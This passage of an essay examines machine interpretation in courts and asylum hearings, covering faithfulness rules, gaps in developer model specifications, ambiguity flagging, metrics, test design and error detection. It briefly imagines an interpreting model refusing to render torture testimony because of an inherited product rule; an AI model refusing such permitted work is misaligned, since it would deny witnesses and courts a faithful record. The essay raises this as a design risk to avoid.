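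A developer who worked only from the code's definition could still build the wrong system, because the definition mentions meaning, content and intent but not manner. The national standards do cover manner. Berbotto, a solicitor and translator, explains in *The Recommended National Standards For Working With Interpreters* that a rendition should carry the speaker's tone, hesitation and force as well as the content. Berbotto adds that courts have adopted the standards unevenly and that many lawyers don't know they exist.

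The code also applies only to "any person" who acts as an interpreter, so nobody is responsible under it when the interpreter is a program. Queensland Courts require interpreters to take an oath or affirmation before they start, which software can't meaningfully do. A court that used a machine would have to assign the duty of accuracy to someone else, such as the supplier, in the contract.

### What the developers' documents add

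Companies that make general-purpose models publish their own accounts of how the models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its general-access Claude models, mentions translation. When Claude translates for someone, that person is a "principal," meaning someone whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party to the conversation, who is not a principal, but needn't represent their interests.

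This works well for a tourist buying a train ticket. In an asylum interview, the model would act on behalf of whoever opened the app, so the applicant would be the other party if the officer opened it, and vice versa. The Federal Court of Australia avoids this by putting the interpreter's duty to the court above any duty to whoever is paying. The constitution's translator example doesn't specify how closely a translation must follow the speaker, or what should change when the person who asked for it has to be neutral.

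A court could probably fill these gaps with its own instructions. Businesses that build products on Claude are called "operators," and Claude should generally follow their instructions, even odd-looking ones, if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them. A court could be the operator or buy from a supplier who is. But Askell and colleagues tell Claude to assume that users may not be able to see the operator's instructions. A lawyer who wants to challenge an interpretation would need to see them, so the court should require the supplier to disclose them.

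Some of Claude's ordinary defaults would also cause trouble. Claude can normally follow an unverified request to avoid cursing, because the request makes it more cautious. In a hearing, however, the cautious choice is to translate the curse. The constitution also gives "Don't discuss emotionally difficult topics with people, even if requested" as an example of a harmless business instruction. If an interpreting product inherited a similar instruction from a customer-service product, Claude might refuse to interpret an account of torture.

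Other parts carry over better. When a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should treat them as information and not obey them, and an interpreting system should treat testimony the same way. If a witness says "don't tell him that", the interpreter should translate it. But if a judge tells the interpreter to stop, that is an order, and the Federal Court of Australia requires interpreters to obey it. The specification therefore has to identify who can direct the system. Preferably, that person would have a button for doing so, so that the system doesn't have to infer which of the judge's remarks are addressed to it.

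OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. This differs from an interpreter's duty, because a cross-examiner intends to expose a contradiction, the witness intends to be believed, and an interpreter should help neither of them. Two of the other values are more useful to a court. As summarised in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and care includes following relevant professional norms. A court could argue that its interpreters' code is such a norm, but a model would still need to know which code applies and what it requires.

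*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a new passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants." This would be a good rule for interpreters if "wants" were changed to "means." Mowshowitz also describes guidance that would be bad for interpreters to follow. When a request is ambiguous, the model should cover all the possibilities if it can, and it should work what it knows from context into its answer silently or naturally. Washington forbids its court interpreters to offer two translations of one word, and silently using the case file could bias how the testimony is interpreted. The guidance isn't wrong for users' requests, which is what OpenAI wrote it for, but a model might well apply the same habits to a witness's answer.

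### The helpful correction

Suppose a witness says that the attack happened on April 31. Someone who asked a model to translate an email containing that date would probably be glad to hear that there is no April 31. The constitution encourages this sort of help. For example, if Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out.

If a witness in a hearing says "April 31", the model should render it as "April 31" and add nothing. Changing the date to April 30 would deny the adjudicator the chance to ask about the mistake. Announcing that the date is impossible would be cross-examining the witness, and it is unnecessary because everyone in the room can hear that the date is wrong.

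If the model isn't sure it heard the date correctly, however, it should report that it didn't hear the number clearly. In Spanish, *treinta y uno* is 31 and *veintiuno* is 21, and a cough could easily hide the difference. The general rule is that an interpreter may raise doubts about what a speaker said or how to translate it, but not about whether it is true. This may be harder for software than for people, since a speech recogniser relies partly on which phrases are likely, and "April 21" is much likelier than "April 31."

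The model should also preserve contradictions. If a witness says the door was locked and ten minutes later says it was open, the model should translate both statements as spoken. A model trained to write coherent text may tend to reconcile them, for example by adding "by then" to the second statement.

Developers have to decide how much to rely on fixed rules and how much on the model's judgment. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment, but accept rules where "the costs of errors are severe enough that predictability and evaluability become critical." Testimony seems a clear case. Askell and colleagues also worry that a model taught a narrow rule without a reason may draw the wrong lesson about what kind of entity it is. For example, a model trained never to correct dates in testimony might also ignore wrong dates in other work. It would be sensible to state the reason with the rule,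 which is that the adjudicator needs to know how the witness gave an answer in order to weigh it. The model would still need judgment to choose English words that serve the same purpose as the original.

### Rules for each feature

The rules below draw on the court codes and on the errors researchers have found in human and machine interpreting. No court or developer has adopted them as a set.

| Feature | What the system should do | What counts as a breach |
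|---|---|---|
| First person | Say "I" for the speaker and "the interpreter" for itself | "He says he put it in the bag" |
| Completeness | Translate every utterance, including asides and repeated questions | A summary, or a skipped sentence with no notice |
| Self-repairs | Keep the abandoned words, the correction and their order | "Three" or "two or three" for "two, no, three" |
| Hedges | Keep each hedge at about the same strength and attached to the same fact | Dropping "I think," adding "maybe," or moving the doubt to another fact |
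| Register | Match the speaker's formality and vulgarity | Turning "trouble" into "an incident," or softening a threat |
| Ambiguity | Keep it if the target language allows, and otherwise report it | Choosing one meaning without telling anyone |
| Unheard speech | Mark the gap and request a repetition | Filling the gap from context, or closing it up |
| The model's own uncertainty | Report it as the interpreter's | Making the witness sound unsure |

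The first-person rule matters more for software than for people because a model may refuse a request or apologise. If the synthetic voice that has been speaking for the witness says "I'm sorry, I can't help with that," it will sound to the court as if the witness is refusing to answer. When the system speaks for itself, it should use a different voice and call itself "the interpreter."

An auditor has to check what each hedge applies to, not just count the hedges. A witness who says *Eran tres, creo que soldados* is sure there were three people and only thinks they were soldiers. Interpreting this as "I think there were three soldiers" keeps the hedge but makes the number doubtful too. If another document gives the number as four, the officer may attribute the difference to poor memory and never ask about it, even though the witness was certain of the number.

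Self-repairs are difficult to interpret when the speaker breaks off in the middle of a word. Suppose a witness says *eran sol... policías* ("they were sol... police officers"). The unfinished word was probably *soldados*, "soldiers," but it might have been something else. If the system translates this as "They were soldiers, no, police officers," it puts a contradiction on the record that the witness may not have been about to say. It is safer to translate it as "They were... police officers" and note that the witness broke off a word after "were," so that anyone who wants to check can listen to the recording.

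The rule on register can require the model to translate an insult as an insult of roughly the same strength, but not to keep the same number of rude words, because swearing differs between languages. Two linguists could disagree about a particular word and still agree that "My father won't accept your offer" is too mild a translation of a sentence that calls a man an idiot.

These rules have to apply to the whole system, not only the language model, because prompting the model to keep hesitations can't restore those the speech recogniser has deleted. A supplier shouldn't be able to blame a component, because the witness is judged on the system's final output.

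The rules also limit what the system should know in advance. Under the Australian standards, judges should consider briefing interpreters before a hearing, and Queensland Courts want lawyers to give interpreters all the relevant materials. A list of names, places and technical terms would help a model just as much. A court could supply the list and withhold the witness's earlier statements so that they don't influence the translation. The court would then get more questions about words the statements would have explained.

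### Keep it, flag it, ask or offer alternatives

When a statement has more than one meaning, the best option is usually to keep the ambiguity in the interpretation, as the Hong Kong interpreter roughly did with "garment." Nobody has to interrupt, and the lawyers can ask what the speaker meant if they want to. But this only works when the target language has a suitably vague expression.

If it hasn't, the interpreter can say that a word has two meanings and name them. This tells the adjudicator what the interpreter knows and lets them decide what to do next. The Federal Court of Australia's code seems to require this, at least when a witness is giving evidence. It interrupts the hearing, possibly for a long time if the lawyers start arguing about the word.

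Asking the speaker is the only option that can settle the meaning, but it gives them a second chance to answer, which may help one side. A badly worded question can also suggest what to say. "Did you mean that they destroyed the house?" invites a yes in a way that "What do you mean by that word?" does not.

Offering alternatives within the translation is the worst choice for live testimony, because it makes the witness appear to waver. It does less harm in a written record that clearly attributes the alternatives to the interpreter.

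Keeping the ambiguity should therefore come first, then flagging it, with a question to the speaker if the person in charge agrees. A system also needs to know how unsure it has to be before it interrupts. Let *q* be the probability that its chosen meaning is wrong, *h* the harm if nobody notices and *c* the cost of an interruption. If a flag would prevent the harm, the system should raise one when:

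q × h > c, or equivalently q > c ÷ h

If an unnoticed error does 20 times as much harm as an interruption, the system should flag any choice with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. In the Turkish example, "he" had a 40% chance of being wrong, so the system should flag it. The harm depends on the word, since a mistake about who hit the witness could decide a case, while a mistake about the colour of a curtain probably couldn't. The system could therefore flag doubt about the colour in the written record without interrupting. The court should decide how to weigh these harms, because a supplier has a commercial interest in a product that rarely interrupts. The formula assumes that the model's probabilities are realistic, which someone would have to test.

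### Who may authorise a question

Under the Australian standards, interpreters direct requests for repetition, clarification or explanation to the judge, not to the lawyer or the witness. This prevents private conversations in a language the court can't follow, like those some interpreters held with children in Swedish asylum hearings. Chatbots normally seek clarification from whoever they are talking to, and Askell and colleagues tell Claude to do this when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But a model interpreting for a witness would have to ask the judge first.

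Getting permission every time a noise drowns out a word would be tedious, so a judge could give the system standing permission at the start to ask speakers to repeat something. These requests add nothing to the testimony and don't suggest an answer. Questions about meaning should need approval each time, because the lawyers may want to object. In an asylum interview, the officer would give permission, and the system should tell the applicant in their own language what it has asked and why. Otherwise, the applicant sees the officer and the system discussing the answer and doesn't know what the problem is.

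Nobody appears to have tested how a flag affects the listener, or compared these four options in a hearing. The adjudicator might blame the witness for a flag. "The answer was unclear" makes the witness sound evasive, while "the interpreter needs help with one word" doesn't. But even the better wording could reduce trust in the witness if the interpreter keeps admitting doubt, because in the live Sydney trials, trust in a consecutive interpreter tended to go with trust in the defendant. These risks are a reason to test flags before using them with real applicants.

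Flags would also fall unevenly across languages. A Turkish speaker's testimony could trigger one for every pronoun whose gender is unclear from context, while a French speaker's might trigger hardly any. A single announcement at the start would be fairer. The system could explain that Turkish uses the same word for "he" and "she," so "he or she" in the English doesn't mean the witness is unsure. That would remove the main objection to "he or she hit me," but only for listeners who still remember the announcement later in the hearing.

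### One answer and three renditions

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The following invented example is meant to be moderately hard.

An asylum officer asks an applicant what happened to him. He answers in Spanish: "Fue el lunes, no, el martes. Me agarraron en el banco. Uno era de la..." A slamming door covers the last word. *Banco* can mean a bank or a bench, and English has no ordinary word that means both. His written application mentions a park and the police.

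| What he said | Compliant | Too smooth | Too doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fue el lunes, no, el martes* | "It was Monday, no, Tuesday." | "It was Tuesday." | "It was Monday or Tuesday." |
| *Me agarraron en el banco* | "They grabbed me at the *banco*." | "They grabbed me on a park bench." | "They grabbed me at a bank or on a bench." |
| *Uno era de la* (last word lost) | "One was from the..." | "One was from the police." | "One was from somewhere, I'm not sure." |

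After the compliant version, the system speaks in its own voice. It says that the interpreter didn't hear the last word, that *banco* can mean a bank or a bench, and that it would like permission to ask about both words. It repeats this in Spanish. If the officer agrees, it asks the applicant to repeat the last word and explain what he means by *banco*, rather than asking, "Was he from the police?"

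The smooth version is the most dangerous because it matches the application. An officer would read it as confirmation, although the software took both "police" and "park" from the file. If the applicant repeats the last word and it is *pandilla*, "gang," his testimony differs from his application. The officer needs to hear that, so a faithful system can hurt the person it interprets for. If the word is *policía*, the officer has real confirmation instead of the software's guess.

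The version that is too doubtful makes the opposite mistake. The applicant corrected himself and settled on Tuesday, but "Monday or Tuesday" makes him sound undecided. "I'm not sure" is worse, because it attributes the interpreter's uncertainty to the applicant. A developer could easily get this result by just telling a model to express more uncertainty.

If the officer refuses to allow the questions, the gap and the note about *banco* should stay in the record. A later reader would then know not to base an argument on either word.

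### Levels of verbatim detail

A court also has to decide how much detail the written record should contain. Transcribers often distinguish between several levels, and *Phonemic Representation and Transcription for Speech to Text Applications* (2022), which deals with Kiswahili, describes three. A verbatim transcript includes everything on the recording, even laughter and broken phrases. An edited transcript leaves out false starts and speech errors. An "intelligent" transcript puts the grammar into standard form and may add pronouns and articles that the speaker omitted. This last kind would be particularly harmful in testimony, because if a Mandarin speaker mentioned a call to the police without saying who made it, the transcriber might add an "I" before translation began.

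Some software offers a sliding scale instead. *Reverb* (2024) describes a speech recogniser from the transcription company Rev with a setting from zero to one that controls how verbatim the transcript is. In one example, the fully verbatim transcript begins "and and if you if you try," the halfway version "and if you if you try," and the non-verbatim version "and if you try." Rev found that caption readers preferred the halfway style.

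The halfway setting would be a poor choice for a court. It dropped the repeated "and" but kept the repeated "if you," and the transcript doesn't show that a repetition was removed. A number such as 0.5 also can't serve as a rule, because an auditor can't tell whether dropping a particular word was a breach. Separate settings for keeping fillers, repetitions, false starts and dialect would be better, with all of them switched on for testimony.

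Dialect needs its own setting because a transcript can record other features of speech exactly and still lose the dialect. The transcripts in *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026), a collection of German recordings for Alzheimer's research, mark pause lengths, fillers, and broken-off words and sentences. They also mark words that the transcriber couldn't understand or had to guess, as an interpreting record should. But the transcribers changed dialect into standard German, writing *haben wir* ("have we") where the speaker said *hamma*. That probably does little harm in dementia research, but in the Iraqi trial recordings the change from dialect to standard Arabic helped turn an admission into a denial.

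Courts could keep two linked versions of a transcript. Wagner and colleagues trained their recogniser on pairs of transcripts, one verbatim and one "intended." They made most of the intended versions by having GPT-4o remove fillers, reduce each false start to its correction and put numbers and dates into a more readable form. "Two, no, three" would become "three." Reformatting dates is also risky, because if a witness says only "the third of the fourth," a program that writes out the month has to choose between April 3 and March 4.

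An applicant could read the clean version on a screen to follow the lawyers' arguments, and a lawyer could use it to find a passage in a long hearing. But if both versions go into the case file, a busy judge will probably read the clean one because it is shorter. The adjudicator's file should therefore contain the verbatim version and the recording but not the clean version, which should carry a label saying that nobody may quote it as the witness's words.

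## How could faithfulness be tested?

A court could run recorded answers containing known hedges, pauses and corrections through a machine interpreter, then ask people who know both languages which of these the interpretation kept. Automatic scoring is much cheaper, but the usual scores can be high even when the machine has changed the speaker's meaning.

### Why common scores mislead

In the Surrey mock trial, the system translated the English line "Thank you. You may read it" into Romanian that meant "Thank you. Maybe you read it," which changed permission into a guess. Braun and Singureanu scored the Romanian with three *metrics*, programs that rate translations automatically. It got 84 on BERTScore, 80 on BLEURT and 92 on COMET.

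BERTScore represents the words in the output and in a human reference translation as lists of numbers, and measures how similar the lists are. BLEURT also compares the output with a reference, but it predicts a quality score after training on human ratings and artificial errors. COMET also learns from human ratings, and it uses the original sentence too.

The high scores for this line aren't very surprising, because "thank you" was right and *poate* ("maybe") is a form of the Romanian verb for "may." Braun and Singureanu warn that BERTScore can overrate words that share a root.

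| English line and Romanian result | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You may read it" became "Maybe you read it" | 84 | 80 | 92 |
| "What did the officer say or do when you woke up?" became "When did you wake up?" | 77 | 63 | 76 |
| "Where had you been earlier that day?" produced nothing | 0 | 7 | 36 |
| Average, consecutive interpreting into Romanian | 71.1 | 56.2 | 69.1 |

The line about the officer scored above average on all three metrics, although it had become a different question.

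The metrics did better over whole tests, where their averages ranked the system's three tasks in the same order as the human NTR scores, with simultaneous interpreting best and interpreting into English worst. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) reports a similar split for large language models used as judges. They ranked whole translation systems well, but simpler metrics with a human reference beat them on individual segments. System rankings can help a court choose between two products, but reliable scores for individual segments also matter because an asylum claim may depend on a single one.

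Downie and Moorkens (2026), in *What do the metrics mean?*, object that metrics measure the relationship between two texts without accounting for what people will use the translation for. A metric does not reflect that a wrong number matters more in a count of attackers than in a story about lunch. Developers originally wanted metrics as a quick way to tell whether a change had improved their software.

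A single combined score also hides trade-offs. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, compared pairs of translation systems whose errors experts had marked. In 26% to 33% of pairs, depending on the dataset, the system that kept the meaning better was not the more fluent one. Current metrics generally give more weight to meaning, which suits courts, but courts also need a separate score for manner.

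### Do metrics notice a missing "uh"?

The disfluency benchmark by Züfle and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings of how well four systems had preserved the speaker's style:

| Metric | Human reference? | Agreement on single utterances | Agreement on ranking systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 as judge | Yes | 40.4 | 92.5 |
| chrF, which compares strings of characters | Yes | 38.2 | 93.1 |
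| GPT-5.2 as judge | No | 37.3 | 86.8 |
| COMET-Kiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference | No | 26.9 | 78.2 |

The figures for single utterances are Kendall's τ correlations multiplied by 100. Zero means no relationship with the human ranking, and 100 means the same order every time. If there are no ties, a score of 40 means that the metric ordered about 70% of pairs the same way people did. COMET-Kiwi's score corresponds to about 63%, and random ordering would give 50%.

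A human reference translation helped in judging manner, but not everything. On the overall quality of single utterances, GPT-5.2 without a reference agreed with people more than chrF did with one (42.1 against 38.6). References are also available only in prepared tests, because in a live hearing nobody has translated the testimony in advance.

The averages hide large differences between languages. For style in single utterances, GPT-5.2 with a reference scored 53.2 in Spanish but 0.8 in Czech, where there was almost no agreement. One person marked most of the items in each language, so the Czech result may partly reflect an unusual marker. The gap is still a good reason to check a metric in each language before trusting it.

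Giving a metric the audio doesn't solve the problem. Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, paired a correct translation with one that was wrong only because of how the speaker had said the sentence, such as where the stress fell. They measured *pairwise accuracy*:

Pairwise accuracy = pairs in which the correct translation scores higher ÷ all pairs

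No metric reliably beat chance, including those that used the recording. The researchers then gave the metrics recordings of the wrong sentences. For two metrics that used only audio as the source, agreement with human ratings fell by just 2 to 3 points, so their scores had depended little on the speech. A court could run both checks on any scoring tool that a supplier offers as proof of quality.

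### Language models as assessors

A language model can explain the errors it finds, which makes it more attractive than a method that gives only a score. In *Comparing Human and AI-Assisted Evaluation of Interpreting Performance*, Korybski, Broś and Szupica-Pyrzanowska (2026) asked ChatGPT-4o to find omissions in 40 transcripts of people interpreting from English into Polish. They compared its lists with those of two trained human raters.

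At best, ChatGPT found 85% of the omissions the raters had marked. Its averages for the three speeches were 40%, 35% and 48%, and its lowest results were under 10%. It usually did well on the first transcript and then got worse as the researchers repeated the task. A customised version with detailed instructions and examples found 60% of the errors in its first text, but only 2% to 28% in later tests on complete texts. It also made up sentences that weren't in the speeches.

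The human raters made mistakes too. On a sample of 100 sentences, the agreement between their error lists was 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and ChatGPT flagged some errors that both had missed. Slator's *Study Finds Strong Correlation Between Expert and GPT-3.5 Interpreting Evaluations* describes earlier work in which a model's scores correlated strongly with human ratings. But the 18 people who gave those ratings often disagreed with one another, which makes the correlation weaker evidence that the model's scores are accurate.

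ChatGPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones are probably better assessors. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found in *CompactQE* that fairly small open models could rank translation systems much as people do. A court could run such a model on its own computers without sending asylum testimony to an outside company. But that result is about written translation and whole systems, and *M-GATE* (2026) warns that language models judge inconsistently across languages, especially those with little training data. For now, a model is more useful for pointing out possible errors to a human marker than for deciding whether a system passes.

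### A test made of pairs

Tests that each target a single difficulty are already common in machine translation. WMT (2026), the field's main annual conference, ran a track for such tests for the eighth year in a row. No public test of this kind appears to exist for testimony.

A good one could use pairs of recorded utterances that differ in a single feature:

| Feature | First recording | Second recording | Failure |
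|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | *Eran tres* ("There were three") | *Creo que eran tres* ("I think there were three") | The same English for both |
| Pause | *Sí, lo vi* ("Yes, I saw him") | *Sí... eh... lo vi* ("Yes... uh... I saw him") | No pause in the second, or an added one in the first |
| Pronoun | *Fui al mercado* ("I went to the market") | *Fuimos al mercado* ("We went to the market") | "We" for "I," or the reverse |
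| Register | *Llegó la policía* ("The police came") | *Llegó la pasma* ("The cops came") | "The police" for both |

With pairs, a system can't pass by adding "I think" to everything, because it would then fail on the plain version. Testers should mix the pairs into longer answers and keep the two versions apart. They should use recordings instead of typed text, since a speech recogniser would delete a spoken "eh" but typed text skips that step. To test the pause, they could make both versions from one recording, so that only the pause differs.

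Testers also need harder items that don't fit neatly into pairs, such as false starts, words with two meanings and answers half covered by noise. The model should respond to some of these by asking the judge for clarification, so the suite should test whether it follows the rules on flagging and first-person speech as well as how it translates.

A supplier that can see the test can tune its product to pass, so the court could publish some examples and keep the rest private. The court should also run each item several times, since a model may interpret the same recording differently each time, and give the same test to qualified human interpreters. Without the interpreters' results, the court couldn't tell whether a model scored poorly because it interprets badly or because the test is unreasonable.

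Testers also have to decide which errors are serious. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, built a test for health information by planting eight kinds of error in correct translations. They classed changing "small" to "very small" as minor, which seems fair for most health advice. In testimony, the difference between a small knife and a very small one might matter, so a court would need its own list of serious errors.

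### A score for manner

Markers could give each feature of an utterance a score *s* of 1 if the rendition keeps it, 0.5 if it weakens it and 0 if it loses it. Each feature also has a weight *w* for its importance. The manner score is the weighted average:

M = Σwᵢsᵢ ÷ Σwᵢ

In *Pues... eh... creo que eran dos, no, tres*, the court might give the discourse marker (*pues*) and the filled pause (*eh*) a weight of 1 each, and the hedge (*creo que*) and the self-repair (*dos, no, tres*) a weight of 3 each, for a total of 8.

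| Rendition | "Well" (1) | "Uh" (1) | "I think" (3) | "Two, no, three" (3) | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Well... uh... I think there were two, no, three." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 ÷ 8 = 1.00 |
| "I think there were two, no, three." | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 |
| "Well... uh... there were three." | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 |
| "There were three." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ÷ 8 = 0.00 |

With equal weights, the second and third renditions would both score 0.5, although the third has lost the speaker's doubt about the number. The weights are a judgment about what matters in testimony. The court should set them with linguists before the test, so that nobody can adjust them to favour a product. It should also publish the results for each feature alongside the average.

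M doesn't penalise additions, so an invented "maybe" has to count as a separate error. It also doesn't measure factual accuracy. "Well... uh... I think there were two, no, four" could score 1.00 because it keeps every feature of manner, even though it gives the wrong number of men.

Critical errors should be counted separately, because an average can hide them. In testimony, these would include a wrong person, number, date or negation, and a guess about an important fact rendered as a certainty. A question omitted without notice should also count, even though the NTR method usually treats an omitted sentence more leniently. Two people should mark each rendition without knowing whether a human or a machine produced it.

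### Asking mock adjudicators

Markers can identify a missing hedge, but they can't establish whether its loss affects how listeners judge the witness. To find out, researchers could play the original answers to people who speak the witness's language and the renditions to English speakers, then ask both groups how certain and how believable the witness seems. Hale's matched-guise tests worked on a similar principle.

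The two groups may differ in more than language, so a third group should hear English renditions that several expert interpreters have agreed on. If researchers assigned English speakers at random to the machine's version or the experts' version, a difference between those two groups would come from the rendition rather than the listeners' culture.

Listeners should judge the witness rather than the interpreter, by answering questions such as "How sure is she that there were three men?" Braun and Singureanu point out that users may miss errors and judge interpreting by its fluency. Asking whether a rendition was "faithful" wouldn't help much either, because people can mean different things by the word. Downie and Moorkens cite a study of a philosophy conference at which every client put fidelity to the speaker's meaning first, but no two agreed on what fidelity meant.

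A system fails this test if it makes witnesses seem either more or less believable. The average change can hide this, because a one-point gain for one witness cancels out a one-point loss for another. Researchers should compare the size of each witness's change with the difference in believability between two good human renditions.

For asylum hearings, the mock adjudicators should also read an application before they hear the testimony. If the application mentions two men, researchers could compare how many adjudicators find a contradiction after hearing "There were three" with how many find one after hearing "I think there were two, no, three."

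### How many utterances are enough?

Suppose a system makes a critical error in a proportion *p* of utterances. If the errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* utterances is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system makes critical errors in 1% of utterances, the chance of finding none in a test of 300 utterances is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if testers find no critical errors in 300 utterances, they can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is no more than about 1%. For a test of n utterances with no critical errors, this upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ n.

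A long hearing might contain 500 utterances. At a rate of 1% per utterance, the system would make five critical errors on average in such a hearing, and the chance of it making none would be under 1%.

| Utterances tested with no critical error | Highest rate still plausible | Average errors in 500 utterances at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 48 |
| 300 | 1% | 5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| 29,000 | 0.01% | 0.05 |

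To be confident that at least 95% of such hearings would have no critical error, a court would need to test about 29,000 utterances and find no critical errors. Few courts could afford to have people mark that many. If testers found just one critical error in 300 utterances, the upper limit on the critical error rate would rise to about 1.6%.

These figures are also too optimistic if the utterances aren't independent. A system that performs poorly on one person's accent will probably make several errors with that person. Statisticians roughly correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of utterances per speaker and ρ measures how alike one speaker's results are, from 0 to 1. If ten people record 30 utterances each and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 3.9. The 300 utterances give only about as much information as 77 independent ones, and even if the test finds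 no errors, the true error rate could be nearly 4%. Recording more speakers helps more than recording more utterances from each one.

### Results for each language

A court needs this evidence for every language in which it uses the system, because a system could pass overall mostly because of its results in Spanish. If testers spread 300 utterances evenly over ten languages, each language gets 30, and a perfect result in Tigrinya would still be consistent with critical errors in up to 9.5% of Tigrinya utterances.

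Each dialect needs separate results too. *Pasma* is slang from Spain, so it would be a poor test of how a system handles a Guatemalan applicant's slang. The Arabic in the disfluency benchmark is Modern Standard Arabic, not a dialect.

Existing data is little help. In their study of speech metrics, Züfle and colleagues used the only current test set they knew of with human scores for speech translation, which consists of academic talks translated from English into German and Chinese. Their tests of tone and speaker gender and the disfluency recordings also start from English speech, not from a witness's language. None of these datasets covers Pashto, Dari, Tigrinya, Amharic or any Mayan language.

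Courts would have to commission new recordings, preferably from paid volunteers telling invented stories, since real asylum interviews are confidential. Finding qualified people to mark the tests may be the hardest part. If a court can't find two for K'iche', it can't know whether the software works in that language and shouldn't use it for testimony. If it does find them, they could also interpret some of the hearings, but one round of marking might inform many hearings they couldn't attend.

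### Confidence flags

Since no practical test can rule out critical errors, a court also needs ways to catch them during and after the hearing. The software can help by flagging renditions it rates as doubtful, but only if its confidence ratings match its accuracy. Among 200 renditions it rates as 95% likely to be right, about 10 should be wrong. If 30 are wrong, the software is overconfident and will flag too few renditions.

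The best evidence on flags comes from medicine. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, showed 65 doctors English discharge instructions and Chinese translations they couldn't read. Some doctors saw an automatic quality label, and others saw a *back-translation*, a machine translation of the Chinese back into English. The labels led to better decisions overall, after allowing for how confident the doctors were. But of nine translations that could have caused moderate or worse harm, the software labelled two as consistent with the original. Doctors who saw the back-translation were better at catching the most dangerous errors.

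Marking doubtful words in a translation may not help much. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers whether Spanish translations of health advice were safe to share. Highlighting errors did not significantly improve their decisions. Back-translations helped, and so did a table of questions with answers taken from the original and from the back-translation. The table worked best, but it would be a poor check on hedges, because software asked how many men there were would answer "three" from both "There were three" and "I think there were three."

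### How back-translation hides an error

Back-translation lets someone check a translation without knowing the other language. It can expose mistakes, as "Can I find the car" did in the Kansas search case, but it can also hide a mistake by reversing it. If a program translates an idiom word for word and then translates it back the same way, the original wording returns intact. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) describes early research in which this happened with "tit for tat."

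A Turkish-speaking witness might say *O bana vurdu*, meaning that a woman hit her, and the software might produce "He hit me." Translating that back into Turkish gives *O bana vurdu* again, which hides the error because Turkish uses *o* for both "he" and "she". Back-translation can also miss a dropped "uh". If the speech recogniser left it out, the back-translation will match the transcript but not what the witness said.

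Back-translation also raises many false alarms. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used it to select 600 of 3,000 translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, for human review. The 600 included 139 major errors, about two-thirds of the total, but the other 461 translations had no major errors. Reviewers can work through a list like that at a desk, but flagging utterances at a similar rate in a hearing would mean interrupting about every fifth one.

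A back-translation that matches the original can also make people too trusting. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) studied people writing in a language they didn't know. Their paper, *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, found that seeing a back-translation made people more confident in the machine translation but didn't improve its quality. In a hearing, an English-speaking judge can use back-translation to check the questions but not the answers, since only the witness knows what the witness said. The software could read each important answer back in the witness's language for the witness to confirm or correct. That takes time, so it should be done only occasionally.

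### A second interpreter and a recording

A qualified interpreter who listens to the machine can catch errors that none of these tools would detect, such as a changed tone or a dropped hedge, before the next question builds on them. For common languages, though, the money is probably better spent on having that person interpret. No published study appears to measure how many machine errors a listening interpreter catches in a hearing, and someone who hears hours of mostly good output may stop paying close attention.

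A recording of the hearing makes later checks possible, although it doesn't prevent errors at the time. It should keep each speaker on a separate track and link each utterance to its translation. The court should also save the software's version, instructions and word list. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a strange answer came from the witness or from a software update.

Reviewing a random sample of utterances after a hearing gives limited protection. If the hearing contains five critical errors and an interpreter checks a random 10% of utterances, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The interpreter should therefore check every passage that the adjudicator plans to rely on, plus a random sample to estimate the software's error rate. The court can turn each confirmed error into a test item and rerun all the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.
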